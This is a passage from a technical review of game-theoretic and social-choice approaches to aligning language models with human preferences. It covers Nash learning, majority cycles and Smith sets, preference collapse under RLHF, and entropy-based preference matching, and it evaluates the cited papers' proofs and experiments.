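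This undermines the proof of Proposition 4, which treats it as clear that always answering A is the unique equilibrium. That is true in Munos and colleagues' game but not under the full-win rule. Under the full-win rule, two draws from the 51/49 mixture win at least 87 percent of comparisons, and ten win more than 99.9 percent. The proposition holds if identical answers split the win.

The paper also covers users whose choices are partly random, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among several options. The model treats each copy of an answer as a separate option, so identical answers automatically share a win. When preferences are very strong, this gives the rule used in the two-draw calculation. With weaker preferences, repeating the same answer raises the win rate, so Proposition 4 fails here too. For example, someone who picks B over one copy of A 99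 percent of the time would pick A half of the time if 99 copies of A stood against one B. This is an odd result, since few people would change their minds because they saw an answer 99 times.

In the game with several draws, the choice of rule affects how often a minority of users gets the answer it prefers. Under the full-win rule, a player wins only with an answer that the user likes strictly better than all the others, so a player gains nothing by repeating another's answer, and rare answers become valuable. An appendix to the latest version of Cai and Zheng's paper gives an example in which a share k/(k+1) of users prefers A and the rest prefer B. For k = 2, two thirds of users prefer A, but the equilibrium gives A 58.6 percent of the time and B 41.4 percent. If identical answers share a win, the same population gets A every time.

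Their example extends to other splits. With two answers and the full-win rule, the ratio of A's probability to B's is (p/(1 − p))^(1/k). The next table uses this formula for the full-win columns and the earlier calculation for the shared-win columns.

| Share who prefer A | One draw, shared win | One draw, full win | Two draws, shared win | Two draws, full win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 51% | 53% | 50.5% |
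| 60% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 55.1% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 90.9% |

In the last row, the policy for two draws answers B 9.1 percent of the time under the full-win rule, though only 1 percent of people prefer it. As k grows, the full-win mixture approaches an even split whatever the population prefers, while the shared-win mixture approaches the population's shares.

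Near an even split, the equilibrium can change with a small departure from the rule that identical answers each win half the time. Suppose the model wins a fraction t of the comparisons where both sides give the same answer, and the rival wins the rest. Always answering A is then an equilibrium only if t is between 1 − p and p, or between 0.49 and 0.51 when p is 0.51. At t = 0.52, the model gives A only 75 percent of the time in equilibrium.

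The full-win rule makes sense as a measure of coverage because it counts the users who don't prefer the rival's answer. It is a weaker basis for training a language model, because two long answers rarely have the same wording even when they make the same recommendation. Suppose A and B can each be worded in 100 ways, and people who compare two wordings of the same answer split evenly. A policy that spreads its answers evenly over all the wordings matches the rival's exact text only 1 percent of the time, so when both sides recommend A, the policy wins 50.5 percent of the time. That is between 49 and 51 percent, so the equilibrium is again to recommend A every time. The full-win rule therefore protects the minority when answers are single words, such as color names, but the shared-win rule is the better approximation for longer text.

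### Training towards the equilibrium

A proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't show that training will find it. With two players, the game is constant-sum, and algorithms that improve a policy by playing it against itself have known guarantees. With three or more players, as Cai and Zheng note, no general theorem ensures that such algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium.

They prove that if every player repeatedly makes a small change in the direction that raises its win rate, and this process settles on a policy, that policy is a symmetric equilibrium. This result is partial because the process might never settle. They also prove a guarantee for *no-regret* algorithms, whose average performance over time approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If a developer runs such an algorithm for T rounds, picks one past version of the model at random, and draws all k answers from it, the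 win rate falls short of k/(k+1) by an amount that shrinks as T grows. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds, and the developer has to store every past version.

The latest version of the paper adds a result about the final model, which a developer could deploy on its own. The result uses an existing algorithm, COMAL, which solves a series of games with a KL penalty and resets the reference model after each one. Cai and Zheng prove that the resulting policies converge to an equilibrium with the optimal guarantee. The proof assumes that when k draws from a policy compete against one more draw from the same policy, the k draws win exactly k/(k+1) of the time. This holds for Plackett-Luce users and when tied copies share the win, but not under the full-win rule. The theorem also requires a starting model with the same support as the equilibrium, and a developer wouldn't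 know that support in advance. It gives no convergence rate.

In the 51 to 49 population, starting from an even split, A wins 1 percentage point more often than B in both the two-player game and the three-player game with shared wins. In the two-player game, the advantage stays at 1 point however often the model gives A, so training raises A's probability until it reaches 100 percent. In the three-player game, the advantage shrinks as A becomes more common, reaches zero at 53 percent and is negative above that. Small enough training steps would therefore take the model to 53 percent, whether it starts above or below that. But an advantage of 1 point or less is hard to measure from a limited number of comparisons, so noise could easily move the model several points away from the equilibrium.

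Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models. They describe a practical version of the algorithm, which scores each sampled answer by how often it wins when combined with k − 1 other samples from the same model, but leave testing it to future work. Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization does train language models in a game with several players, though with a different payoff. Cai and Zheng also acknowledge that users may not want to read many answers, and that a program choosing for them can make mistakes. To help the 49 percent who prefer B, such a program would have to identify them.

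## Many possible answers judged by a few raters

A real prompt has far more than two possible answers, and the more there are, the more likely it is that each one loses a majority vote to some other. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Kaizhao Liu, Qi Long, Zhekun Shi, Weijie Su and Jiancong Xiao prove that when a few raters rank very many answers, there is almost never one that beats every other by majority vote, so the equilibrium of Nash learning is almost always mixed. They conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without an added penalty. The proofs support the claim about mixing, but whether mixing helps minorities depends on where the cycles in the majority preferences come from.

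### The condition for a mixed equilibrium

Liu and colleagues assume that each rater ranks all the answers from best to worst and that no two answers tie in a majority vote. An odd number of raters guarantees that there are no ties. Under these assumptions, a pure equilibrium exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winning response, and the equilibrium policy then always gives that response. The proof has two steps:

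1. Suppose that always giving some answer y\* is an equilibrium policy. No rival wins more than half the time against it, so no other answer beats y\* by majority. Since there are no ties, y\* must beat every other answer.
2. Suppose that y\* beats every other answer. Any policy that sometimes gives something else then loses to a rival who always gives y\*, so it is not an equilibrium policy.

The first step fails if ties are possible. With four raters, an answer might beat some alternatives and tie with the others two to two. Always giving that answer is then an equilibrium policy, although the answer is not a Condorcet winning response.

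The paper's four-answer example has a cycle but a pure equilibrium. Each number is the share of people who prefer the answer in the row to the answer in the column:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 50% | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| y2 | 49% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| y3 | 54% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| y4 | 53% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

The first three answers form a cycle. If they were the only ones, the equilibrium policy would give y2 two thirds of the time and y1 and y3 one sixth each, by the margin rule for three-answer cycles. But y4 beats all three, by as little as 51 to 49, so the equilibrium policy always gives y4.

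Developers don't know the true percentages, so they train a neural network to estimate them. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that errors in the estimates don't matter for finding a majority winner, provided that every estimate falls on the correct side of 50 percent. This is hard to achieve when there are many answers, because a winner among 1,000 answers must win 999 comparisons. In the table above, suppose the network estimates that 49 percent prefer y4 to y3, when the true figure is 51. The estimates then have no winner, and the equilibrium gives y3 half the time and y2 and y4 a quarter each, even though a majority prefers y4 to every other answer. The two-point error alone has made the model's answers varied.

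### The Smith set

Liu and colleagues prove that any set of answers without ties divides in exactly one way into ranked tiers, where every answer beats all those in lower tiers. Each tier is either a single answer or a group of at least three with a majority cycle that includes every member. The top tier is called the Smith set, and when there is no majority winner, the equilibrium uses only answers from this set.

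An equilibrium policy gives only answers from the Smith set. If it sometimes gave others, a rival could copy the policy but redraw until it got an answer from the set. The rival would tie with the original policy on average when the original gave an answer from the set, and win on average when the original gave any other. It would then win more than half the time overall, which is impossible against an equilibrium policy. If the policy never gave an answer from the Smith set, any member of the set would beat it.

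The equilibrium uses all of a three-answer Smith set, but it can leave out members of a larger one. The paper shows this with a table of percentages for four answers, and one way to produce that table is with three raters who rank the answers as follows:

- Rater 1: y1, y2, y3, y4
- Rater 2: y2, y3, y4, y1
- Rater 3: y4, y3, y1, y2

A two-to-one majority of the three raters prefers y1 to y2, y2 to y3, y3 to y4, and y4 to y1, so all four answers are in the Smith set. The only equilibrium policy gives y1, y2 and y3 one third of the time each. It never gives y4, because y4 does only as well as y3 against y1 and y2, and a majority prefers y3 to y4. Against this mixture, y4 wins only 44 percent of comparisons.

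In these rankings, the mixed policy never produces y4, the first choice of rater 3, who is one of only three raters. It produces y3 a third of the time, although no rater ranks y3 first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can overlook some preferences in this example and call for methods that protect every answer in the Smith set.

### Four cases for comparing the two methods

Scores can put the answers in the same order as the majorities do only if there are no cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that such scores always exist when there are no cycles. There is also a majority winner in that case, because repeatedly moving from an answer to one that beats it must eventually stop. Liu and colleagues use these facts to sort populations into four cases and compare what each method does without a KL penalty.

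| Majority preferences | Reward maximization | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly | Always gives the majority winner | Always gives the majority winner |
| No cycle, but Bradley-Terry fails | Always gives one answer, possibly not the winner | Always gives the majority winner |
| A cycle and a majority winner | Always gives one answer, possibly not the winner | Always gives the majority winner |
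| No majority winner | Always gives one answer | Mixes at least three answers |

In the first case, the answer with the highest score beats every other answer by majority, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the higher-scoring answer in any pair gets more than half of the preferences. Both methods therefore always give that answer.

The paper illustrates the second case with the five rankings from the color example, where reward maximization chooses red although blue is the majority winner. The Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these rankings imply that 57.6 percent of people prefer red to blue, but only 40 percent do.

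Nash learning gives more varied answers than reward maximization only in the last case. In the second and third, its advantage is that it reliably finds the majority winner, which doesn't help people who dislike that answer.

### How often a majority winner exists

Three answers can be ranked in six ways, so any population can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues drew sets of these shares at random in a simulation, and about 6 percent produced a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012), which also assumes that all sets of shares are equally likely, gives the exact value as 1/16, or 6.25 percent.

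Most results for more answers rely on another assumption, *impartial culture*, in which each rater independently picks a ranking and all rankings are equally likely. Under this assumption, three raters produce a cycle among three answers 5.6 percent of the time (1 in 18). This probability approaches 8.8 percent as the number of raters grows, according to the limit formula in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025).

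A cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of answers grows. The proof divides the answers into separate groups of three. With three raters, each group independently has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, so with 99 answers, the chance that none of the 33 groups forms one is about 15 percent. This chance falls exponentially as more answers are added. But many of these cycles are far from the top of the ranking and don't affect the equilibrium.

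The probability of a majority winner falls more slowly. For n answers and m raters, it is proportional to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three raters the probability falls as 1/√n, with five as 1/n^(2/3), and with larger odd panels the rate approaches 1/n. May proved in 1971 that the probability tends to zero under impartial culture, and Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the exact rate for odd panels. Liu and colleagues showed that the rate also holds, apart from logarithmic factors, when some answers are more popular than others.

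For three raters under impartial culture, the probability that there is a winner among n answers is close to 2.78/√n − 2/n. This approximation is a hand calculation, and its leading constant comes from an integral in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (Berchenko and Liu, 2026).

| Number of answers | Chance of a majority winner (three raters) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 68% |
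| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 3% |

Liu and colleagues checked their rate with simulations in which one answer was up to 1.65 times as popular as each of the others. They simulated a million panels per setting, with three to six raters and 100 to 400 answers. The chance that the popular answer won fell at the predicted rate in every setting.

The simulations are better evidence than the theorem for realistic numbers of answers and raters, because the theorem's upper bound contains very large constants. Even if all answers are equally popular, the bound drops below 100 percent only with more than about 10^30 answers for three raters, and about 10^73 for five. One of its factors, (2B/A)^(2m), grows exponentially with the number of raters m, where B and A are the highest and lowest popularity weights that the theorem allows. For large panels, the bound is therefore almost uninformative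 at any practical number of answers.

Impartial culture also leads to very large Smith sets. Berchenko and Liu proved that, for a fixed odd number of raters, the probability that the Smith set contains every answer approaches 1 as the number of answers n grows, confirming a conjecture Liu had made with earlier colleagues. Small Smith sets with more than one member are extremely rare. For three raters, the probability of a three-answer set falls as n^(−3/2), much faster than the probability of a single winner. With 1,000 answers and three raters, the Smith set contains all 1,000 answers a little more than 80 percent of the time.

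The Nash equilibrium never gives an answer if all the raters prefer the same alternative to it. When there are few raters, this excludes most answers. With 1,000 answers and three raters who rank them at random, only about 29 answers on average have no alternative that all three raters prefer. With five raters, the figure is about 157. Liu and colleagues take a large Smith set as a sign that Nash learning could preserve preferences for every response, but even when all 1,000 answers are in the Smith set, a three-rater equilibrium typically uses fewer than 3 percent of them.

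### Small panels and large populations

The setting with unequal popularity is the Luce model, in which each answer has a positive weight. A rater picks a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. It follows that a rater ranks answer y above answer y' with probability

λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(y'))

where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The preferences of the whole population therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and if one answer has the largest weight, it is the majority winner. By the first case in the comparison of the two methods, reward maximization and Nash learning would both always give that answer.

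The theorem gives the opposite result because it concerns the votes of m raters drawn from this population, with m fixed as the number of answers grows. Suppose there are 100 answers, and one has a weight of 1.65 while the others have a weight of 1. In the population, 62 percent prefer it to any given alternative. It beats all 99 alternatives only about 1 percent of the time in a panel of three, but more than 99.9 percent of the time in a panel of 401. The small panel produces cycles because, among 99 alternatives, there is almost always one that two of the three raters rank higher.

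Under impartial culture, the population splits 50 to 50 on every pair of answers, so all policies tie and any policy is an equilibrium, including one that always gives the same answer. If there are 100 answers and a developer trains on the votes of three raters, the equilibrium is usually mixed, but a second panel from the same population would produce a different mixture.

*On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) describes the setting of Liu and colleagues, where a few raters judge a huge number of candidates, as the opposite of an election, where a large electorate chooses among a few. Liu and colleagues argue that language models fit their setting because the number of raters is finite while the number of possible responses can be infinite.

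That argument has some force, since a developer can only learn from the votes it has. If the raters are also the people the model should serve, such as the members of a small committee, a cycle in their votes is a real feature of the group's preferences. But developers usually treat raters as a sample of a much larger public. Munos and colleagues define the preference function as the choice of a random person. In their game, an equilibrium that mixes answers because of a small sample is therefore an error, and more raters would remove it.

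The number of answers may also have to be very large before a majority winner becomes unlikely. In one extension, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a majority winner still tends to zero as the number of answers grows, even if just under half of the raters have arbitrary fixed preferences and the rest follow the Luce model. But suppose that 49 of 101 raters have the same favorite and the other 52 rank answers at random. Another answer beats the favorite only if at least 51 of those 52 raters prefer it, and the probability of that is about 1 in 85 trillion. Even with a billion other answers, the favorite beats all of them more than 99.99 percent of the time.

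The theorem requires the popularity of the best and worst answers to differ by no more than a fixed factor. This is plausible for a list of good answers to one prompt, but not for all possible strings of text, because most strings are nonsense. There are enough possible strings for the limit to matter, but the list of good answers is much shorter.

Real raters might disagree more strongly than the Luce model allows, so random rankings are not necessarily the worst case. Sauermann showed that some distributions of rankings make a majority winner much rarer than impartial culture does, contrary to an earlier claim. Such distributions would describe populations with real cycles, which would remain however many people voted.

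In the Luce model, by contrast, all raters draw their rankings from the same distribution, so no minority has lasting preferences of its own. The losing side of a vote is whoever happened to rank the answers differently that time. When a policy gives several answers in this model, the extra answers reflect chance differences between a few raters, although Liu and colleagues treat such a policy as preserving minority preferences. Testing the claim about minorities would require a population with distinct groups, as in the three-group example of Munos and colleagues, and a check of how often each group gets an answer it likes.

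### Paraphrases and cloned answers

Many of the possible answers to a prompt are paraphrases of each other. People are nearly indifferent between paraphrases, so majority votes between them are close to ties, which makes cycles more likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that if many voters rank k options at random and all the contests are nearly tied, the chance of a majority winner is about k/2^(k−1). For three options it is 75 percent, compared with 91 percent without the condition that contests are close. For ten options it is 2 percent.

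Ten paraphrases of the same recommendation will therefore rarely include one that beats all the others. If people prefer each paraphrase to any answer with different content, the Smith set contains only these paraphrases. The equilibrium is then almost always mixed, but the model makes the same recommendation every time.

The same thing can happen in the population split 51 to 49 between answers A and B. As long as people care more about which answer they get than how it is worded, no wording of B is in the Smith set. The equilibrium may still mix several wordings of A, which meets the paper's definition of a mixed strategy. The theorem counts each wording as a separate answer, so its large n mostly reflects how many ways an answer can be phrased.

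Under maximal lotteries, a recommendation also cannot gain probability by having more wordings. This is the second property that Brandl and colleagues proved, and voting theorists call it cloning-consistency. *Clones* are options that every rater ranks next to each other. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which uses voting rules to rank AI agents, argues for maximal lotteries partly because of this property, since a benchmark often contains near-copies of the same agent or task.

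Reward maximization doesn't have this protection. In the color example, adding three paraphrases of the answer "blue" to the data changes the average win rates to 52 percent for red and 54 percent for blue, so the method now chooses blue even though no rater's preferences have changed. The equilibrium policy chooses blue with or without the paraphrases.

Other rules also satisfy cloning-consistency, including random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and gives that voter's favorite. Brandl and colleagues point out that random dictatorship also satisfies population-consistency, the condition on merged groups of voters in their theorem, but not the stronger requirement on how clones divide their share. According to Brandl and Brandt, no rule without randomness can satisfy both population-consistency and cloning-consistency. If the rule must also pick a majority winner, maximal lotteries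 are essentially the only choice.

Real paraphrases are only approximate clones, since someone may prefer the shorter one or dislike a particular word. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls exact independence of clones a very weak guarantee because two generated texts are rarely identical, and a developer could satisfy the exact version by merging the data of identical answers. The paper argues for methods whose results change little when someone adds an answer that closely resembles an existing one. Maximal lotteries can fail this requirement even though they are cloning-consistent, because a small difference in wording can decide a nearly tied contest.

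### Cycles in real preference data

How often real preferences lack a majority winner depends heavily on what people are choosing. *BallotRank* (2026) reports the share of contests with a majority winner in three collections of ranked-choice contests. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) gives figures for a broader collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities.

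| Data | Share with a majority winner |
|---|---|
| 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States | 99.6% |
| 1,070 local council elections in Scotland | 98.7% |
| 22,309 polls on a free online voting service | 73.6% |
| The broader collection, all contests | 86% |
| The broader collection, city rankings only | 37% |

The online polls resemble the rating of model answers more than public elections do. The polls with a winner had an average of 9 options and 33 ballots. Even so, about three quarters of all the polls had a majority winner, and in those, Nash learning would always give the same answer.

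A contest can lack a winner because of ties as well as cycles. In the broader collection, 8 percent of contests had an unbeaten option that tied with at least one other, and in another 6 percent every option lost to some other option. For city rankings, the figures were 28 and 35 percent. Always giving an unbeaten answer is an equilibrium policy, so Nash learning doesn't need to mix answers in contests that have one.

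Data on AI outputs are scarcer. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked professional designers to compare images from four image generators. Two groups of five designers judged nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, with 80 prompts for each. For every criterion, the designers agreed significantly more than raters who rank at random would, but their agreement was moderate, similar to that of people ranking sushi or movies. This is evidence that impartial culture does not describe real raters. Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking for majority cycles before training on any new preference dataset, as one of three tests of whether the data contain a consistent signal.

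Some cycles in research are artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It changed which quality decided each comparison, so that one answer beat another on honesty and lost to a third on helpfulness. The four resulting datasets had between 216 and 363 examples each. They are useful for testing whether a preference model can represent a cycle, but they don't show that majorities of people hold cyclic preferences.

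Language models can also have cyclic preferences when they act as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models for this on two public datasets, varying the order of the answers to reduce position bias. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such cycles as the result of one model using several rankings, each consistent on its own and applied some of the time. If a developer replaces human raters with such a model, a mixed equilibrium may reflect the judge's shifting criteria instead of disagreement among people.

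A direct test would need a large group of people to rank many answers to the same prompt, and none of these datasets contains such rankings. Common training data doesn't provide this test either. Zhu and colleagues note that two large image-preference datasets have only one annotator per comparison in their training data, and that another omits its raters' identities. One vote per pair doesn't show what a majority prefers, and without identities researchers can't tell whether a cycle comes from groups with different tastes or from a few inconsistent raters.

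## Making the model's answers match the population's shares

In the 51 to 49 population, a model that gives A 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent is playing a mixed strategy. *Preference matching* is a stricter standard that requires each answer's probability to equal its share of support, so the model would have to give A 51 percent of the time and B 49 percent.

With more than two answers, the shares need a definition. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, define them with Bradley-Terry scores. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for reward maximization.) The target share of answer y is

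s(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r(y')) over all possible answers y')

A model that matches the population's shares gives any two answers in the same ratio as people split between them. If five people prefer a for every three who prefer b, the model gives a five times for every three times it gives b. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, Nash learning and reward maximization without a penalty both miss this target because they always give the highest-scoring answer.

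### Preference collapse

Developers normally add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, which preserves some variety. Xiao and colleagues show that the resulting shares generally don't match the population's, even if the reward model describes human preferences perfectly. With two answers and a penalty weight τ (1/β in the earlier formula) of 1, the trained model's odds of giving A are the starting model's odds multiplied by the population's odds, so they match the population's only if the starting model favored neither answer. The following table shows the result for two populations.

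| Starting probability of A | Trained model, if 51% prefer A | Trained model, if 70% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 51% | 70% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 95.5% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

In the first row, the trained model mostly answers B although 70 percent of people prefer A. A weaker penalty reduces the influence of the starting model but exaggerates the majority's share, as in the earlier example with β = 10.

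Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias *preference collapse*, in which the model practically ignores the minority. They used two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to generate two answers to each prompt in a dataset and see how common the conditions for collapse are. For most pairs, the starting model gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's split was much more even. They suspect that the starting model's splits are so uneven partly because the answers differ in length. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of about one half, a text ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely.

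This explanation also weakens the link to minority opinions. Two texts can differ a thousandfold in probability because one is wordier, even if both make the same recommendation. The measurement shows that the starting model distorts the choice between two particular strings, but it doesn't show how often the model suppresses an opinion.

Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL penalty with any other f-divergence doesn't remove the bias, because the starting model's probabilities still enter the solution. Stopping training early can reduce the bias but not eliminate it, because even the objective's optimum doesn't match the population's shares.

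### The matching regularizer

A 2023 review, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), had already described the distribution that RLHF aims at as a design choice, and suggested that other distributions might fit varied preferences better. Xiao and colleagues worked backwards from the distribution they wanted. They added an unknown term R(π), a function of an answer's own probability, to the reward and solved for it:

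1. The policy maximizes the sum of π_i · (r_i + R(π_i)) over all answers i, where π_i is the probability of answer i and r_i its reward.
2. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another changes nothing, so r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R'(π_i) has the same value for every answer.
3. In a matched policy, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + π · R'(π) = −log π + constant.
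4. The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants have no effect on which policy is best, because C₁ adds the same amount to every policy and C₂/π averages out to C₂ times the number of answers. That leaves −log π, whose average is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of variety. The converse also holds, because the average reward plus the entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the policy and the target. The matched policy is therefore the unique optimum, provided that the model can represent any distribution and training finds the best one.

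The model's answers match the population's shares only if the entropy bonus has a weight of exactly 1. If 70 percent of people prefer A, a weight of 0.5 makes the model produce A 84 percent of the time, and a weight of 2 makes it produce A 60 percent of the time. A reward model whose gaps are twice too large has the same effect as a weight of 0.5. Matching therefore requires correctly scaled rewards, while plain reward maximization only requires the right answer to score highest. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models typically overfit their data, and they treat the scale as a setting to tune.

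### Matching in practice

The entropy bonus also rewards meaningless text. OPT-1.3B trained with the bonus reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. (Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the average token probability and is low for natural text.) Llama-2-7B answered a question about bird migration and then repeated the word "thank" over and over.

This happens largely because there are so many possible strings. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which makes about 10^47 ten-token strings. Even if a good answer scores 20 points above nonsense, the formula makes it only about 500 million times as likely as any single nonsense string, so the nonsense strings together get nearly all of the probability. Reward models are also trained on little nonsense and may score it too high.

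Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to text whose probability under the starting model is above a threshold α, and use the ordinary KL penalty below it. They prove that the answers above the threshold still match the target relative to one another. In their experiments α was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Almost no complete answer has a probability that high, so these values make sense only if the software applies the threshold to individual tokens, whereas the theorem concerns whole answers.

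This version was tested on a public dataset of human preferences with 112,000 training examples. The trained model generated two answers to each test prompt, and its split was compared with the reward model's split using KL divergence, where 0 means a perfect match. The table shows the average divergence for each setting at its best threshold.

| Model | τ | Usual KL penalty | Matching regularizer |
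|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The reductions range from 13 to 41 percent. Xiao and colleagues' abstract gives the largest for each model, 29 and 41 percent. The remaining gaps are large. The best result in the table is about 0.69, the score of a model that always gives one of two equally good answers. The measure also compares the model with a reward model rather than with people, so it can't show whether any minority got more of what it wanted.

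The paper's own measure of output variety, entropy, also fell in all 18 settings. Average answer length rose from between 89 and 131 tokens to between 207 and 257. The reported entropies are too small for whole answers, so they are probably averages per token, and the total entropy of an answer may still have risen because the answers were longer. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which trained Pythia models with an entropy bonus, points out that a model can trivially raise this bonus by writing more.

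### Later methods

The KL penalty consists of an entropy bonus and a penalty for text that the starting model finds unlikely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives them separate weights in a method called Soft Preference Learning. With an entropy weight of 1 and no second penalty, the method reduces to matching. A small second penalty keeps some of the starting model's influence, which helps avoid nonsense but introduces some bias. For example, suppose the starting model gives A 90 percent of the time and 51 percent of people prefer A. The trained model gives A 90.4 percent of the time if both weights are 1, and 56.5 percent of the time if the second weight is lowered to 0.1.

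Both methods assume that one score per answer describes the population, which fails in the color example. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores give target shares of 51 percent for red, 38 percent for blue and 11 percent for green, but 60 percent of these people rank blue first, 40 percent red, and none green. A model that matched the scores would still misrepresent the population. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a more general 2025 result that training on pooled comparisons departs from the average of individual choice probabilities by an amount that depends on how widely preferences vary.

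*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) tries to infer the groups' sizes from the comparisons. Pairwise percentages limit the possible sizes but don't always determine them. For instance, the share of people who rank an answer first can't exceed its lowest win rate against any other answer. In the color example, these limits are 40 percent for red, 60 percent for blue and 0 for green. They add up to 100 percent, so they must be the actual shares. The method aligns the policy in proportion to the population, and developers can adjust a setting to shift it towards the Condorcet winning response.

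### Changing the payoff of the game

All of these methods abandon or modify Nash learning's two-player game. Shi and colleagues asked whether a different payoff within the game could make the model's answers match the population's shares. They replaced the preference function P with Ψ(P), where Ψ is any function from percentages to numbers. The first player maximizes this payoff and the second minimizes it. With Ψ(t) = t, the game is ordinary Nash learning. With Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)) and Bradley-Terry preferences, the payoff is the difference between two scores, so the game reduces to reward maximization.

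They first worked out which payoffs keep the known properties of Nash learning. All the conditions in the table assume that no two answers tie, and the last two also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winning response if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Also mixes answers if there is none | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2), and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
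| Gives only answers from the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |

The first condition requires only that the payoff for losing a majority vote is always lower than the payoff for a tie, and that the payoff for winning is never lower than for a tie. A policy that sometimes gives another answer then scores below Ψ(1/2) against a rival who always gives the majority winner. The payoff doesn't have to increase with the size of the majority, so the policy would still choose the majority winner even if a 51 percent win had a higher payoff than a 99 percent win.

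The second condition requires that a win raises the payoff by at least as much as the corresponding loss lowers it. The first player can then average at least Ψ(1/2) by copying the rival's mixture. Any single answer that loses to another scores less than Ψ(1/2) in the worst case, so if every answer loses to some other answer, the equilibrium policy must mix answers.

If losses are penalized more than wins are rewarded, the equilibrium policy may always give an answer that loses to every other. Suppose a win by some margin earns that margin and a loss is penalized by three times the margin. Three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next by 70 to 30, and all three beat a fourth answer by 51 to 49. Mixing the three evenly averages −0.13 against a rival who does the same, while always giving the fourth answer averages −0.03. The equilibrium policy is therefore pure and always gives the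 fourth answer.

The third condition makes wins and losses balance, so the game is symmetric and its value is Ψ(1/2). If a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, the first player benefits when both players choose answers from the same cycle. Suppose there are two cycles, and each answer in the upper one narrowly beats every answer in the lower one. The first player wants to choose from the same cycle as the rival, and the rival wants to choose from the other, as in matching pennies. Both therefore randomize between the cycles, and the model sometimes gives answers from outside the Smith set.

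The log-odds payoff satisfies all three conditions, so it extends reward maximization to populations that Bradley-Terry doesn't fit, while keeping the model's answers in the Smith set. A payoff that depends only on which side won is not continuous at 1/2, but Shi and colleagues prove that it also keeps the answers in the Smith set.

### Asymmetric preference models

The third condition matters in practice because developers train on a neural network's estimates of P. The network's estimate for y over y' and its estimate for y' over y must add up to 1. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), the same requirement makes the two players' payoffs add up to a constant. Shi and colleagues name three preference models in use that don't guarantee it, including the one in Munos and colleagues' original work on Nash learning. A network that reads two answers one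 after the other might estimate 60 percent for answer A when A comes first and 45 percent for answer B when B comes first, which adds up to 105 percent.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) also concludes that practical models must preserve this symmetry to guarantee answers from the Smith set. One remedy is to run the network in both orders and average the results (here, 57.5 and 42.5 percent), which doubles the computation for each comparison. Shi and colleagues leave the design of networks with built-in symmetry to future work.

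### No smooth payoff guarantees a match

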